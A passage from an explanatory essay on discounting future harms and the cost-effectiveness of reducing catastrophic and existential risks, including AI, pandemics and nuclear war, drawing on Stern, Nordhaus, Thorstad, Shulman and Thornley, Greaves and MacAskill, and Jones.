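*Pure time preference* means counting a person's welfare for less only because it comes later. The rest of the formula is the *wealth effect*. If people in 2126 are much richer than people today, an extra dollar will do less good then than now.

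HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued to British officials in February, used 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth in spending per person, and 1 for the last term. A value of 1 means that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The formula gives 0.5% + 2% × 1 = 2.5%, and the Treasury added 1% for unpredictable risks to reach 3.5%. After a century of 2% growth, people would be about seven times as rich, so their greater wealth alone would cut the weight of an extra pound to about a seventh.

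Growing richer makes extra money less useful to people, but it does not make another year of life less valuable to them. The Treasury's guidance therefore left out the wealth effect for health and lives, and discounted them at 1.5%. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study that the Treasury commissioned, recommended a different method with a similar result. Officials would convert health effects into money, increase the value of health with incomes, by perhaps 2% a year, and then apply the ordinary rate. An analyst who discounts deaths at the ordinary rate but keeps the value of a statistical life fixed for a century in effect assumes that people's lives matter less because they are richer.

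The wealth effect can also work in reverse, because a catastrophe could leave its survivors poorer than people are today, making an extra dollar worth more to them. Freeman and Groom therefore recommended a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3% for projects such as pandemic preparedness, which help most when society is in trouble. Both rates fall for benefits more than 30 years away. With those lower rates included, a benefit in 100 years keeps about 34% of its weight if it comes from protection against disaster, and about 8% if it comes from an ordinary project.

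### How much difference the rate makes

The table shows how much of its weight a loss keeps at several discount rates.

| When the loss happens | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | 95% | 91% | 74% | 51% |
| In 30 years | 86% | 74% | 41% | 13% |
| In 100 years | 61% | 37% | 5% | 0.1% |
| In 300 years | 22% | 5% | 0.01% | 1 part in 650 million |

Without discounting, a $1 billion program to protect 8 billion people breaks even if it reduces the chance of disaster by about 0.003 percentage points. If the disaster would strike in 100 years, the required reduction rises to 0.06 points at a 3% annual discount rate and 2.7 points at 7%. If it would strike in ten years, the required reduction is only 0.006 points, even at 7%.

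Discounting therefore makes little difference when a disaster may be near. Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction from AI within ten years. Halving the weight of that loss matters much less than the disagreement about its probability. The concerned experts and skeptical forecasters in the 2023 study gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 160.

### Whether the date alone matters

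Pure time preference is the only part of the formula that could make a death count for less just because it comes later. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The Stern Review also rejected it for decisions that cause large, irreversible losses in the future. Stern's formula included a rate of 0.1% a year, the figure whose history Sandman traced, but only to allow for the chance that humanity would go extinct.

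The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. It is no excuse that the child was not yet born. Parfit pointed out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years. In a 1992 essay, Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen compared time with distance, since nobody thinks a death matters a little less with each mile. They accepted that future benefits may be uncertain, or may go to richer people, but argued that analysts should account for uncertainty and wealth directly, because neither grows by a fixed percentage every year.

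Nordhaus argued from how people behave. In his 2007 model, investments earned about 5.5% a year, so a climate policy that returned only 1.4% would leave future generations poorer than if people today invested the same money elsewhere. This is a good argument about the cheapest way to help future people, but it does not show that their welfare matters less. It is also weak where no amount of money could make up for the loss, as with extinction.

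The numbers 5.5% and 1.4% come from putting different values into the Ramsey formula:

- *Stern:* 0.1% + 1.3% × 1 = 1.4%. A dollar in 100 years keeps 25% of its weight.
- *Nordhaus:* 1.5% + 2% × 2 = 5.5%. A dollar in 100 years keeps 0.5% of its weight.

The gap is a factor of about 53, with pure time preference contributing a factor of about four and the wealth effect multiplying that by about thirteen. The two economists disagreed much less about deaths than about money, because only pure time preference could apply to deaths. After a century, Stern's 0.1% rate leaves 90% of a death's weight, and Nordhaus's 1.5% leaves 23%.

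Nordhaus also objected that a rate near zero requires too large a sacrifice from people today. He imagined a flaw in the climate that would reduce world consumption by 0.1% every year, starting in 200 years and continuing forever. On Stern's assumptions, people today should give up 56% of a year's consumption to prevent it. Raising pure time preference alone to 1.5% reduces the figure to about 0.3%. The economist Partha Dasgupta similarly argued that if investment is productive and the future has no end, a very low rate can require the present generation to save an extreme amount for the benefit of richer later ones.

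Freeman and Groom show that a small positive rate of pure time preference is only a rough remedy. In an economy that never grows, a planner with a zero rate would be indifferent between a hospital now and one in 1,000 years. At 0.5%, the planner would still consider two hospitals in 140 years as good as one today. The philosopher Paul Kelleher instead proposes counting all welfare equally and deciding separately how much sacrifice is fair to ask of people today.

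Another defense of discounting is that people may care more about their contemporaries. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that a generation may give some priority to its own members, provided that it also accepts duties to later ones. Many people feel this way, but a yearly discount rate expresses this priority poorly. A child born this year is a contemporary, yet at 1.5% a year her death at 50, in 2076, would count for less than half as much as a death today. People born in 2200 and 2300 are all strangers to everyone alive now, yet the same rate gives the later group less than a quarter of the weight of the earlier one. Special concern for contemporaries supports a single reduction in weight for everyone not yet born, and gives no reason to discount a future disaster that would kill people alive today.

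### What experts recommend and governments use

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 experts about the right risk-free discount rate for long-term public projects. The median answer was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. In the working-paper version, recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, but more than 90% of the experts would accept a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%.

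The experts agreed less about pure time preference. Freeman and Groom report that the mean answer was 1.1%, the median 0.5%, and the most common answer zero. In a later survey of philosophers, the median was zero.

The choice between a discount rate of zero and one of 0.5% a year hardly changes how much a disaster this century counts, but it largely decides the argument about the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate is 100 trillion future people. Discounted at 0.5% a year, they count for about 20 billion, and nearly all of that weight goes to people born in the next few centuries.

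British and American official rates are higher than most of these answers. In September 2026 the British Treasury announced that it would lower its rate to encourage investment, as Reuters reported in *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The headline rate fell from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The Treasury added the new approach to *The Green Book* (2013), its manual for judging public projects, on October 28, 2026.

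US agencies must assess regulations using discount rates of both 3% and 7%, according to *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a government guide to counting the costs of regulation. The Biden administration adopted a 2% rate in 2023, but the White House budget office withdrew that change in February 2025 and restored the 2003 rules, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes. For federal programs, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored rules from 1992 that set a rate of 7%. Shulman and Thornley also use 7% in their estimates.

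The American figures come from financial markets. Freeman and Groom explain that the 3% is the average after-inflation return on long-term government debt over the 30 years before 2003, and that the 7% approximates the pretax return on private investment. Those returns help a government decide whether a dam is a better investment than a factory, but they don't measure how much less a death matters if it happens later.

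Britain also lowers its discount rate for effects in the distant future, because the right rate is uncertain. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A loss in 100 years keeps 37% of its weight at 1% and 0.1% at 7%, for an average of about 19%. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same average, while the midpoint rate of 4% would leave only 2%. Over longer periods, the equivalent rate approaches the lowest rate that might be right.

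### Whether anyone will be there to benefit

Someone who rejects pure time preference still has a reason to count distant gains for less, because humanity may not survive to enjoy them. A 20% risk of extinction per century reduces the weight of the future as much as a discount rate of about 0.2% a year. The objection to estimates of trillions of future lives rests on this point, and Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* develops that objection into a general result.

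1. Suppose each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*.
2. Humanity has a 1 − *r* chance of surviving one century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving two, and so on. Multiplying each chance by *v* and adding them all up gives *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* as the expected value of the future. At a risk of 0.1% this is 999*v*, or 999 centuries.
3. A program cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*.
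4. If humanity survives, it gains this century as well as the expected value of the later ones. The total is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals *v*/*r*.
5. The program's value is the extra chance of survival times what survival is worth: *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The table shows that a program that removes a tenth of the century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is high or low. When the risk is high, the program removes more danger, but survival is worth less because another disaster will probably follow soon.

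| Risk per century | Risk after the program | Extra chance of survival | Value of surviving | Value of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2 percentage points | 5 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 percentage points | 100 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.01 percentage points | 1,000 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

Even a program that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the starting risk is higher. Lowering the risk from 2% to 1% is worth half a century, but lowering it from 20% to 19% is worth only a twentieth of a century.

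These values are not small, though they are far below the trillions of lives in some estimates. If a century contains 10 billion lives, removing one part in 40,000 of its risk is worth 250,000 lives, as many as a good health charity could save with $1 billion. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive and assume a 20% risk, the program would have to remove one part in 6,400 to save as many. Including future generations makes the program look about six times as valuable. Thorstad accepts that such work could be quite valuable and objects only to calling its value astronomical.

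Reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are better than this one. Suppose the next century is worth twice as much as this one, the century after that three times as much, and so on. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth half as much as this century if the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much as this century if it is 0.2%. A program that lowered the risk in every future century would also be worth more, but if all centuries are equally valuable and the risk starts at 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth would add only five-ninths of a century's value. In both cases, the higher the risk, the less it is worth to reduce it by a tenth.

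### If the danger passes

One reply is that the danger is temporary. People often credit this idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought civilizations go through a "time of perils" when they first gain the power to destroy themselves, and become much safer if they learn to control it.

The calculation then has two parts. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level. Call the value of the future from that point *S*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

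*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than *f* × *v*. The second part is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by *S*, the value of being safe. With a 20% risk per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, *S* is 999 centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of reaching safety by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.6 percentage points, which is worth about 16 centuries. Without the later fall in risk, the same program would be worth a tenth of a century.

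The table gives Thorstad's results for the same program, in centuries of human life. (Thorstad's text gives 160 for the case just described, but the formula and the paper's own table give 16.)

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
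| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk of catastrophe now brings a large gain only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterward is very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend a great deal on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

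Thorstad doubts the reasons people give for expecting such a fall:

- *Humanity will become wiser.* Sagan and Ord both hope for this, but neither explains how it would cut the risk many times over. Thorstad argues that even uniting the world under one government would make preventing extinction at most about twenty times as important to those in charge, because the largest countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people.
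- *Richer societies will buy more safety.* Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which they do, and in which the risk eventually falls toward zero. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which pessimists say they have never done.
- *People will settle other planets.* That would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks together. A colony on Mars might be little protection against a hostile AI or an engineered disease.

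Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by helping someone manage the other risks. This may be the most important case for people who worry mainly about AI.

Defenders of the reply need to show only that the risk might fall. If there is a 1% chance that the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, the program's expected value is at least 1.6 centuries, sixteen times what it would be if the risk stayed at 20% forever. Thorstad's criticisms give reasons to think that future less likely, but they do not show that its probability is close to zero. However, this defense makes most of the program's value depend on an unlikely future, so anyone who distrusts arguments based on small chances of enormous gains has reason to distrust it.

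### Other errors in common estimates

Thorstad measures how ignoring other causes of extinction affects a well-known calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They assumed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would remove 1% of the risk of extinction from a biological disaster, and that without extinction, 10 billion people would live on Earth at any time for a million years. Using one of their three methods, they estimated the biological risk at 0.005% to 0.014% per century.

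| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18–$50 |
| Total extinction risk is 20% in every century | $7,100–$20,000 |
| The spending also reduces risk only in this century | $35,000–$100,000 |

The last row corrects the separate mistake of crediting a program today with lowering the risk for the next million years. Present generations have little control over risks that far ahead. If this generation runs a one-in-ten risk of extinction, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average per generation down to one in a million.

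Thorstad compares these costs with those of the best health charities, which save a year of life for about $100. The corrected program costs far more than that, but it might still meet the standard of governments, which often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life. With the highest of the three estimates of biological risk, 0.5% to 2% per century, the corrected cost is only $250 to $1,000. All these figures leave out the smaller pandemics that the same spending might prevent, so they understate its value to people alive today.

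Many estimates also assume that the population will stay near 10 billion, or grow until it fills the available space. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which women average 1.66 children and at most 30 billion more people are ever born, even if nothing kills humanity off. Nobody can forecast birth rates centuries ahead with any confidence. But Thorstad points out that if the projection is roughly right, persuading people to have more children could add far more future lives than preventing extinction would.

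## What more spending would achieve

An extra dollar can do more good when spent on a small problem than on a large one. Suppose one disease kills a million people a year and already receives billions of dollars, while another kills 10,000. If an extra $1 million would save 50 people from the common disease or 500 from the rare one, the money should go to the rare one. *Tractability* is how much of a problem additional effort would solve, and *neglectedness* is how little effort the problem already receives.

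The effect of more spending depends on how much is already being spent, because each further dollar tends to achieve less, as it does for health charities. Suppose that every doubling of yearly spending on a danger lowers the risk by the same amount. Going from $10 billion to $20 billion would then lower the risk by as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, but the extra spending would be $10 billion instead of $100 million.

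Projects can also reduce each other's benefits. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a network that watches wastewater for new diseases would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk. Whichever came second would remove only 0.25, because the first would already have halved the total.

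Returns to spending sometimes increase rather than diminish. For example, a half-built space telescope finds no asteroids. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this can happen but think diminishing returns are more common. They call neglectedness crucial to their argument, and they are not sure that the far future would still deserve priority if the world already spent 10% of its income on it. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of longtermism.

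Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on preventing an AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year, and American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019. The AI figure is based on an estimate for 2020. If spending has grown since then, an additional dollar will achieve less than older calculations suggest.

### Why results are hard to measure

Researchers can compare deaths in villages that received mosquito nets with deaths in villages that did not. No one can make such a comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose a program lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade from 1.85% to 1.75%. Even if the decade could be run 10,000 times with the program and 10,000 times without it, the expected result would be about 175 catastrophes with the program and 185 without, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. In reality the decade happens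 only once, most likely without a catastrophe whether or not the program exists.

Death figures eventually show when a health program is ineffective, but a program to prevent catastrophe can look successful every year even if it is ineffective. The asteroid search is a partial exception, because astronomers can count the asteroids they have found. AI safety has no comparable measure, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide estimates of what the work achieves.

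### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley make the most detailed case for government spending. They leave out the far future and apply the method American agencies already use for safety rules.

1. *The risk.* They take Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people, or about 1.85% per decade.
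2. *The cost.* Ten years of their recommended measures would cost about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Some $300 billion of this would go to preventing pandemics, through better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and wastewater monitoring. Nuclear risk and AI would get up to $10 billion each.
3. *The effect.* They expect the measures to lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
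4. *American lives.* The disaster would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 lives in expectation.
5. *The value.* At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is more than the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion, so the spending passes a cost-benefit test even without counting people born later.

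Most of these choices make the spending look less worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value of a life and the highest official discount rate, and they assume the government pays the full cost at the start and gets no benefit until the end. They also leave out foreigners and every disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people. With an $11.8 million value of life, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk they think more likely, the benefit is about $8 trillion, twenty times the cost.

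### The number that decides the result

The 0.1-point estimate is weak because Shulman and Thornley do not derive it. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds that match everything known about this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. They call this a low bar. But the thought experiment only restates the estimate, so someone who doubted the figure would still doubt it.

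The table keeps their cautious assumptions and changes only the risk reduction. The last column divides the cost by everyone saved, not only Americans.

| Risk reduction | American lives saved | Value after discounting | Return per dollar | Cost per life, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 18,150 | $65 billion | $0.16 | $800,000 |
| 0.1 points | 181,500 | $646 billion | $1.60 | $80,000 |
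| 0.5 points | 907,500 | $3.2 trillion | $8.10 | $16,000 |

If the spending reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points, it costs more than the benefit to Americans, even on more generous official figures. With the current $14.2 million value of life and a 3% discount rate, that benefit is about $194 billion, less than half the cost. To break even, the spending would have to reduce the risk by about 0.06 points on the cautious assumptions, or about 0.02 on the generous ones.

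A cut of 0.1 points would remove about one-eighteenth of the decade's 1.85% risk, and a cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter. The larger cut is a great deal to expect from $400 billion, because much of the danger comes from other countries' weapons and from technology that does not exist yet. In the biosecurity estimate that Thorstad criticized, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion would remove only 1% of the risk. If the $400 billion did no better, the cut would be about 0.02 points and the return about 30 cents on the dollar. But their figure was deliberately cautious, and it was for strengthening health care in general, not for measures chosen to stop the worst diseases.

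The estimate also depends on the risk being as high as Ord thinks. If the true risk for the decade were 0.185%, cutting it by 0.1 percentage points would mean eliminating more than half of it.

Shulman and Thornley have a firmer argument for the pandemic measures, which make up most of the cost, because it does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, or with a 1% chance each year. Lowering that chance by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This assumes the measures would remove a fifth of the risk, which Shulman and Thornley think is easy to achieve but do not demonstrate.

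### Good for a government, less good for a donor

Most of the people saved would live outside the United States. Spending $400 billion to lower the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is far less than the American government pays to save a life, but about twenty times the $4,000 that the best health charities need. To match those charities, the same spending would have to lower the risk by 2 percentage points, which is more than the whole risk for the decade.

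No health charity could spend anything like $400 billion at $4,000 a life. The comparison therefore matters more to a donor with a few million dollars than to a government with hundreds of billions. A donor can also choose the best part of the package, and the cost per life may vary widely between parts. If the $10 billion for AI produced half of the 0.1-point reduction, it would save 2.5 million lives at $4,000 each, the same as the charities. The other $390 billion would save the remaining 2.5 million at $156,000 each.

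Which spending is best depends on whose lives the funder counts. Shelters where a few thousand people could survive and later rebuild would save hardly anyone alive today, so they do badly on an ordinary cost-benefit test, but they might prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley suggest paying for them with what citizens would willingly give for the sake of future generations. If each American gave $5, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

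### A billion dollars for AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If so, it would save 80,000 of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation, or one for every $12,500. This is less than the $80,000 per life for the government package but about three times what the best charities need to save a life. The $12,500 figure is slightly too low, because the risk estimate covers the whole century and many people alive today would die of other causes before a catastrophe in, for example, the 2080s.

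Counting future people changes the result. Greaves and MacAskill find that, even on their smallest estimate of the future population, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives, or 4,000 times as much as $100 spent on mosquito nets.

The reduction of 0.001 percentage points rests on two guesses: that the risk is 0.1%, and that more spending would remove 1% of it. Greaves and MacAskill read expert opinion as putting the risk at 1–10%. The next table shows how the cost of saving a life changes under other guesses, counting 8 billion people and nobody in later generations.

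| Risk of catastrophe | Share that $1 billion removes | Risk reduction | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.05 points | $250 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.001 points | $12,500 |
| 5% | 0.01% | 0.0005 points | $25,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00001 points | $1.25 million |

How much AI safety work reduces the risk matters as much as how large the risk is. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can still find mosquito nets the better purchase, and someone who thinks it fairly safe can prefer AI safety if the work is effective enough. Public argument concentrates on the size of the risk, and there is less evidence about how effective the work is.

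### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) asked how much spending would be worthwhile in total. Jones starts with COVID-19, when Americans in effect gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of national income per head. Spread over ten or twenty years, that is 5–10% of income a year. This is a ceiling because it assumes the spending would remove the whole risk.

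Jones then built a model of the best amount to spend. It counts only people alive today. The main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about ten years, half of which spending could remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part, and each further year's GDP would eliminate half of whatever was left. The best policy, by Jones's calculation, is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The answer varies with the assumptions:

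| Change to the main case | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

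The percentages appear to be much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, removing all of the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's income to each person. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost more than that, 158% of a year's income, and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in this March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of a life in years of income but treats ten years of spending as a single unit of cost.

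When both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the main case returns about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.4%. The best amount would also be zero in most of the random runs. Jones still concludes in the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, but the mismatch puts that conclusion in doubt.

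The corrected result is not good evidence against spending either, because Jones is extremely pessimistic about how much spending would reduce the risk. On the main assumptions, the first $1 billion would remove about one part in 80,000 of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume that it would remove one part in 100, roughly 800 times as much. If they are right, the first $1 billion spent against a 1% risk would save 33,000 American lives in expectation, worth $330 billion at Jones's value of life. Only better knowledge of what safety work achieves, not economic theory, could settle a disagreement that large.

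### Several catastrophes at once

Both calculations so far test whether one package of spending is worth its cost. A government facing several disasters might repeat the test for each and fund every project that passes. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can lead to the wrong choices when the projects are very large.

In the simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at a known date unless someone prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that later date. On the common assumption that an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable when income halves, preventing one disaster while the other still happens is worth 40% of consumption. Each project therefore passes the test on its own. The table shows what happens if the country carries out neither, one or both, starting from a consumption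 of 100. A welfare score closer to zero is better.

| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 25 | −5.00 |
| One | 65 | 32.5 | −4.62 |
| Both | 42 | 42 | −4.73 |

The country should prevent one disaster and accept the other. After it has given up 35% of its consumption, a further sacrifice hurts more, and preventing the remaining disaster is worth only 33%. Other dangers can also make a project more attractive. If only one disaster threatened, preventing it would be worth 33%, so the country should not give up 35%. The threat of a second disaster means people may be poorer in the future, which raises the value of protecting what they will have left.

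Starting with the worst disaster and working down the list can also lead to the wrong policy. In another of their examples, a country faces three disasters and should prevent the worst if it can prevent only one. Preventing all three is better still, but the best policy is to prevent the two smaller ones and accept the risk of the largest.

Martin and Pindyck applied their method to seven real dangers, using numbers they call rough. If an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable when income halves, the best policy prevents deadly viruses, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. If it becomes sixteen times as valuable, the best policy also prevents a climate catastrophe, but no longer prevents bioterrorism or storms. A climate catastrophe is the least likely of the seven, at 0.4% a year, but would cut consumption by about 20% on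 average, so it matters far more to people who put great weight on avoiding severe poverty.

None of this applies to small projects. The $400 billion package would cost the United States about 0.14% of its GDP each year, too little to change what an extra dollar is worth, so Shulman and Thornley can judge it by the ordinary test. A program on the scale Jones recommends would be too large for that test. Many small projects can also add up to a large one, so even if separate calculations show that preventing each disaster on a long list is worth the cost, it doesn't follow that a country should prevent them all.

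### Whether efforts help or backfire

All these estimates assume that spending lowers the risk, but it might raise it. Taking nuclear missiles off high alert makes an accidental launch less likely, but a rival might then see a better chance of destroying them before they could be launched. Shulman and Thornley recommend this step but acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of their nuclear proposals.

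The philosophical version of this worry is called *cluelessness*. Even a trip to the shops can change who meets whom, and so which people are born centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out when someone compares two choices. Spending on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to say the work is no more likely to succeed than to do damage.

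That is probably right, but being more likely to help than to harm is a weak guarantee. Suppose $1 billion has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.001 points, the same as Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. At even odds the expected reduction would be zero, and at 45 to 55 the spending would raise the expected risk. An error of a few percentage points in a judgment that nobody can test would reverse the conclusion.

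A deeper problem is that donors may not know which considerations matter. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. The best plan might have been to bring on the scientific revolution sooner, but nobody had that idea, and this person might have paid to spread Christianity by force instead. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a careful person can set aside some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of, then act on the best estimate available. This defends the donor's reasoning but does not make the plan any more likely to work, since the medieval donor could have followed the same advice and made the same choice.

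In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) doubts that preventing near-term extinction makes a vast future much more likely. When researchers can measure the effects of an action, such as a health program, those effects fade within decades, and Grilo expects the same of preventing extinction. Preventing it in one year might mostly lead to only slightly better worlds, such as one where the last person dies a year later.

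Greaves and MacAskill's answer is the idea of a *persistent state*, a condition that tends to last once the world is in it. Extinction is the clearest example, and they think survival is another. A reader of Grilo's essay compared the situation to that of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on an island, whose only way home is a dangerous week on a raft. Someone who survives the week gains decades of life rather than just one more week. Another reader, Owen Cotton-Barratt, argued similarly that preventing a death adds a great deal to life expectancy unless the person was about to die of something else.

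The castaway comparison holds only if the danger passes, which Thorstad doubts. Evidence from health programs cannot show whether it will, since nobody has measured any program's effects over thousands of years. Grilo's objection does not affect the $12,500 estimate, because that figure counts only people alive now.

### Research first, or saving for later

If nobody knows which programs work, it may be better to find out before paying for them. Suppose a donor with $1 billion believes no existing catastrophe program beats a charity that saves a life for $4,000. The donor could spend $50 million on research that has a one-in-ten chance of finding a program ten times as good as the charity. If the research succeeds, the remaining $950 million saves about 2.4 million people in expectation. If it fails, the money goes to the charity and saves 237,500. The expected total is about 450,000, compared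 with 250,000 if the donor gives everything to the charity immediately.

Greaves and MacAskill use this possibility to argue that it is very hard to show that nothing can be done about the far future. A critic would have to show that no present program helps, that none will become available later, and that research could not find one. But research is worth paying for only if it can produce an answer and somebody acts on it. A trial can show whether a mask keeps out a virus or whether a monitoring network spots a new disease early. It is much harder to design a trial that shows whether a treaty has made war less likely.

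The other possibility is to save, and Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a country could set up a fund that pays out when a good enough opportunity appears. Risky investments such as shares and housing earned about 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. Future governments might misuse the money, but even a 90% chance of that over a century is a risk of only about 2% a year. Some funds have lasted a long time. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, most of it to be spent after 100 years and the rest after 200, and by 1990 the gifts had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million.

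At a more modest 5% a year, $1 billion would grow to about $11.5 billion in fifty years. With a 2% yearly chance of losing it all, the expected amount is still about $4.2 billion. The fund would also have fifty more years of research to guide it. Saving makes sense for a danger that stays about the same from one century to the next, such as a large asteroid. It is a poor plan for a danger that may come within ten years, as some AI researchers fear, because a fund that is still growing when the disaster arrives will not have helped prevent it.

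## Whether people being harmed now have a stronger claim

Two people can agree on every number so far and still disagree about where the money should go. One might fund the program that saves the most lives on average, while the other funds a hospital ward because the patients are suffering now. "Suffering now" covers several different reasons for choosing the ward, and a case from the philosopher Johann Frick helps to separate them.

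A miner is trapped underground and will die unless rescuers reach him. The rescue would use up money that could instead make the mine safer for the 100 other people who will ever work there, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. That would save two lives on average, so the break-even rule favors the safety measure. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, as Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. Someone who agrees with Frick might give any of these reasons:

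- *Identity.* The rescuers know who the trapped miner is.
- *Certainty.* He will certainly die without help, while any one of the others will probably be fine.
- *Size.* He would lose his whole life, while each of the others would bear only a slightly higher risk.
- *Responsibility.* The mine's owner may have caused the collapse and owe him a rescue.
- *Need.* He is already in a terrible position.

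### Knowing who the victim is

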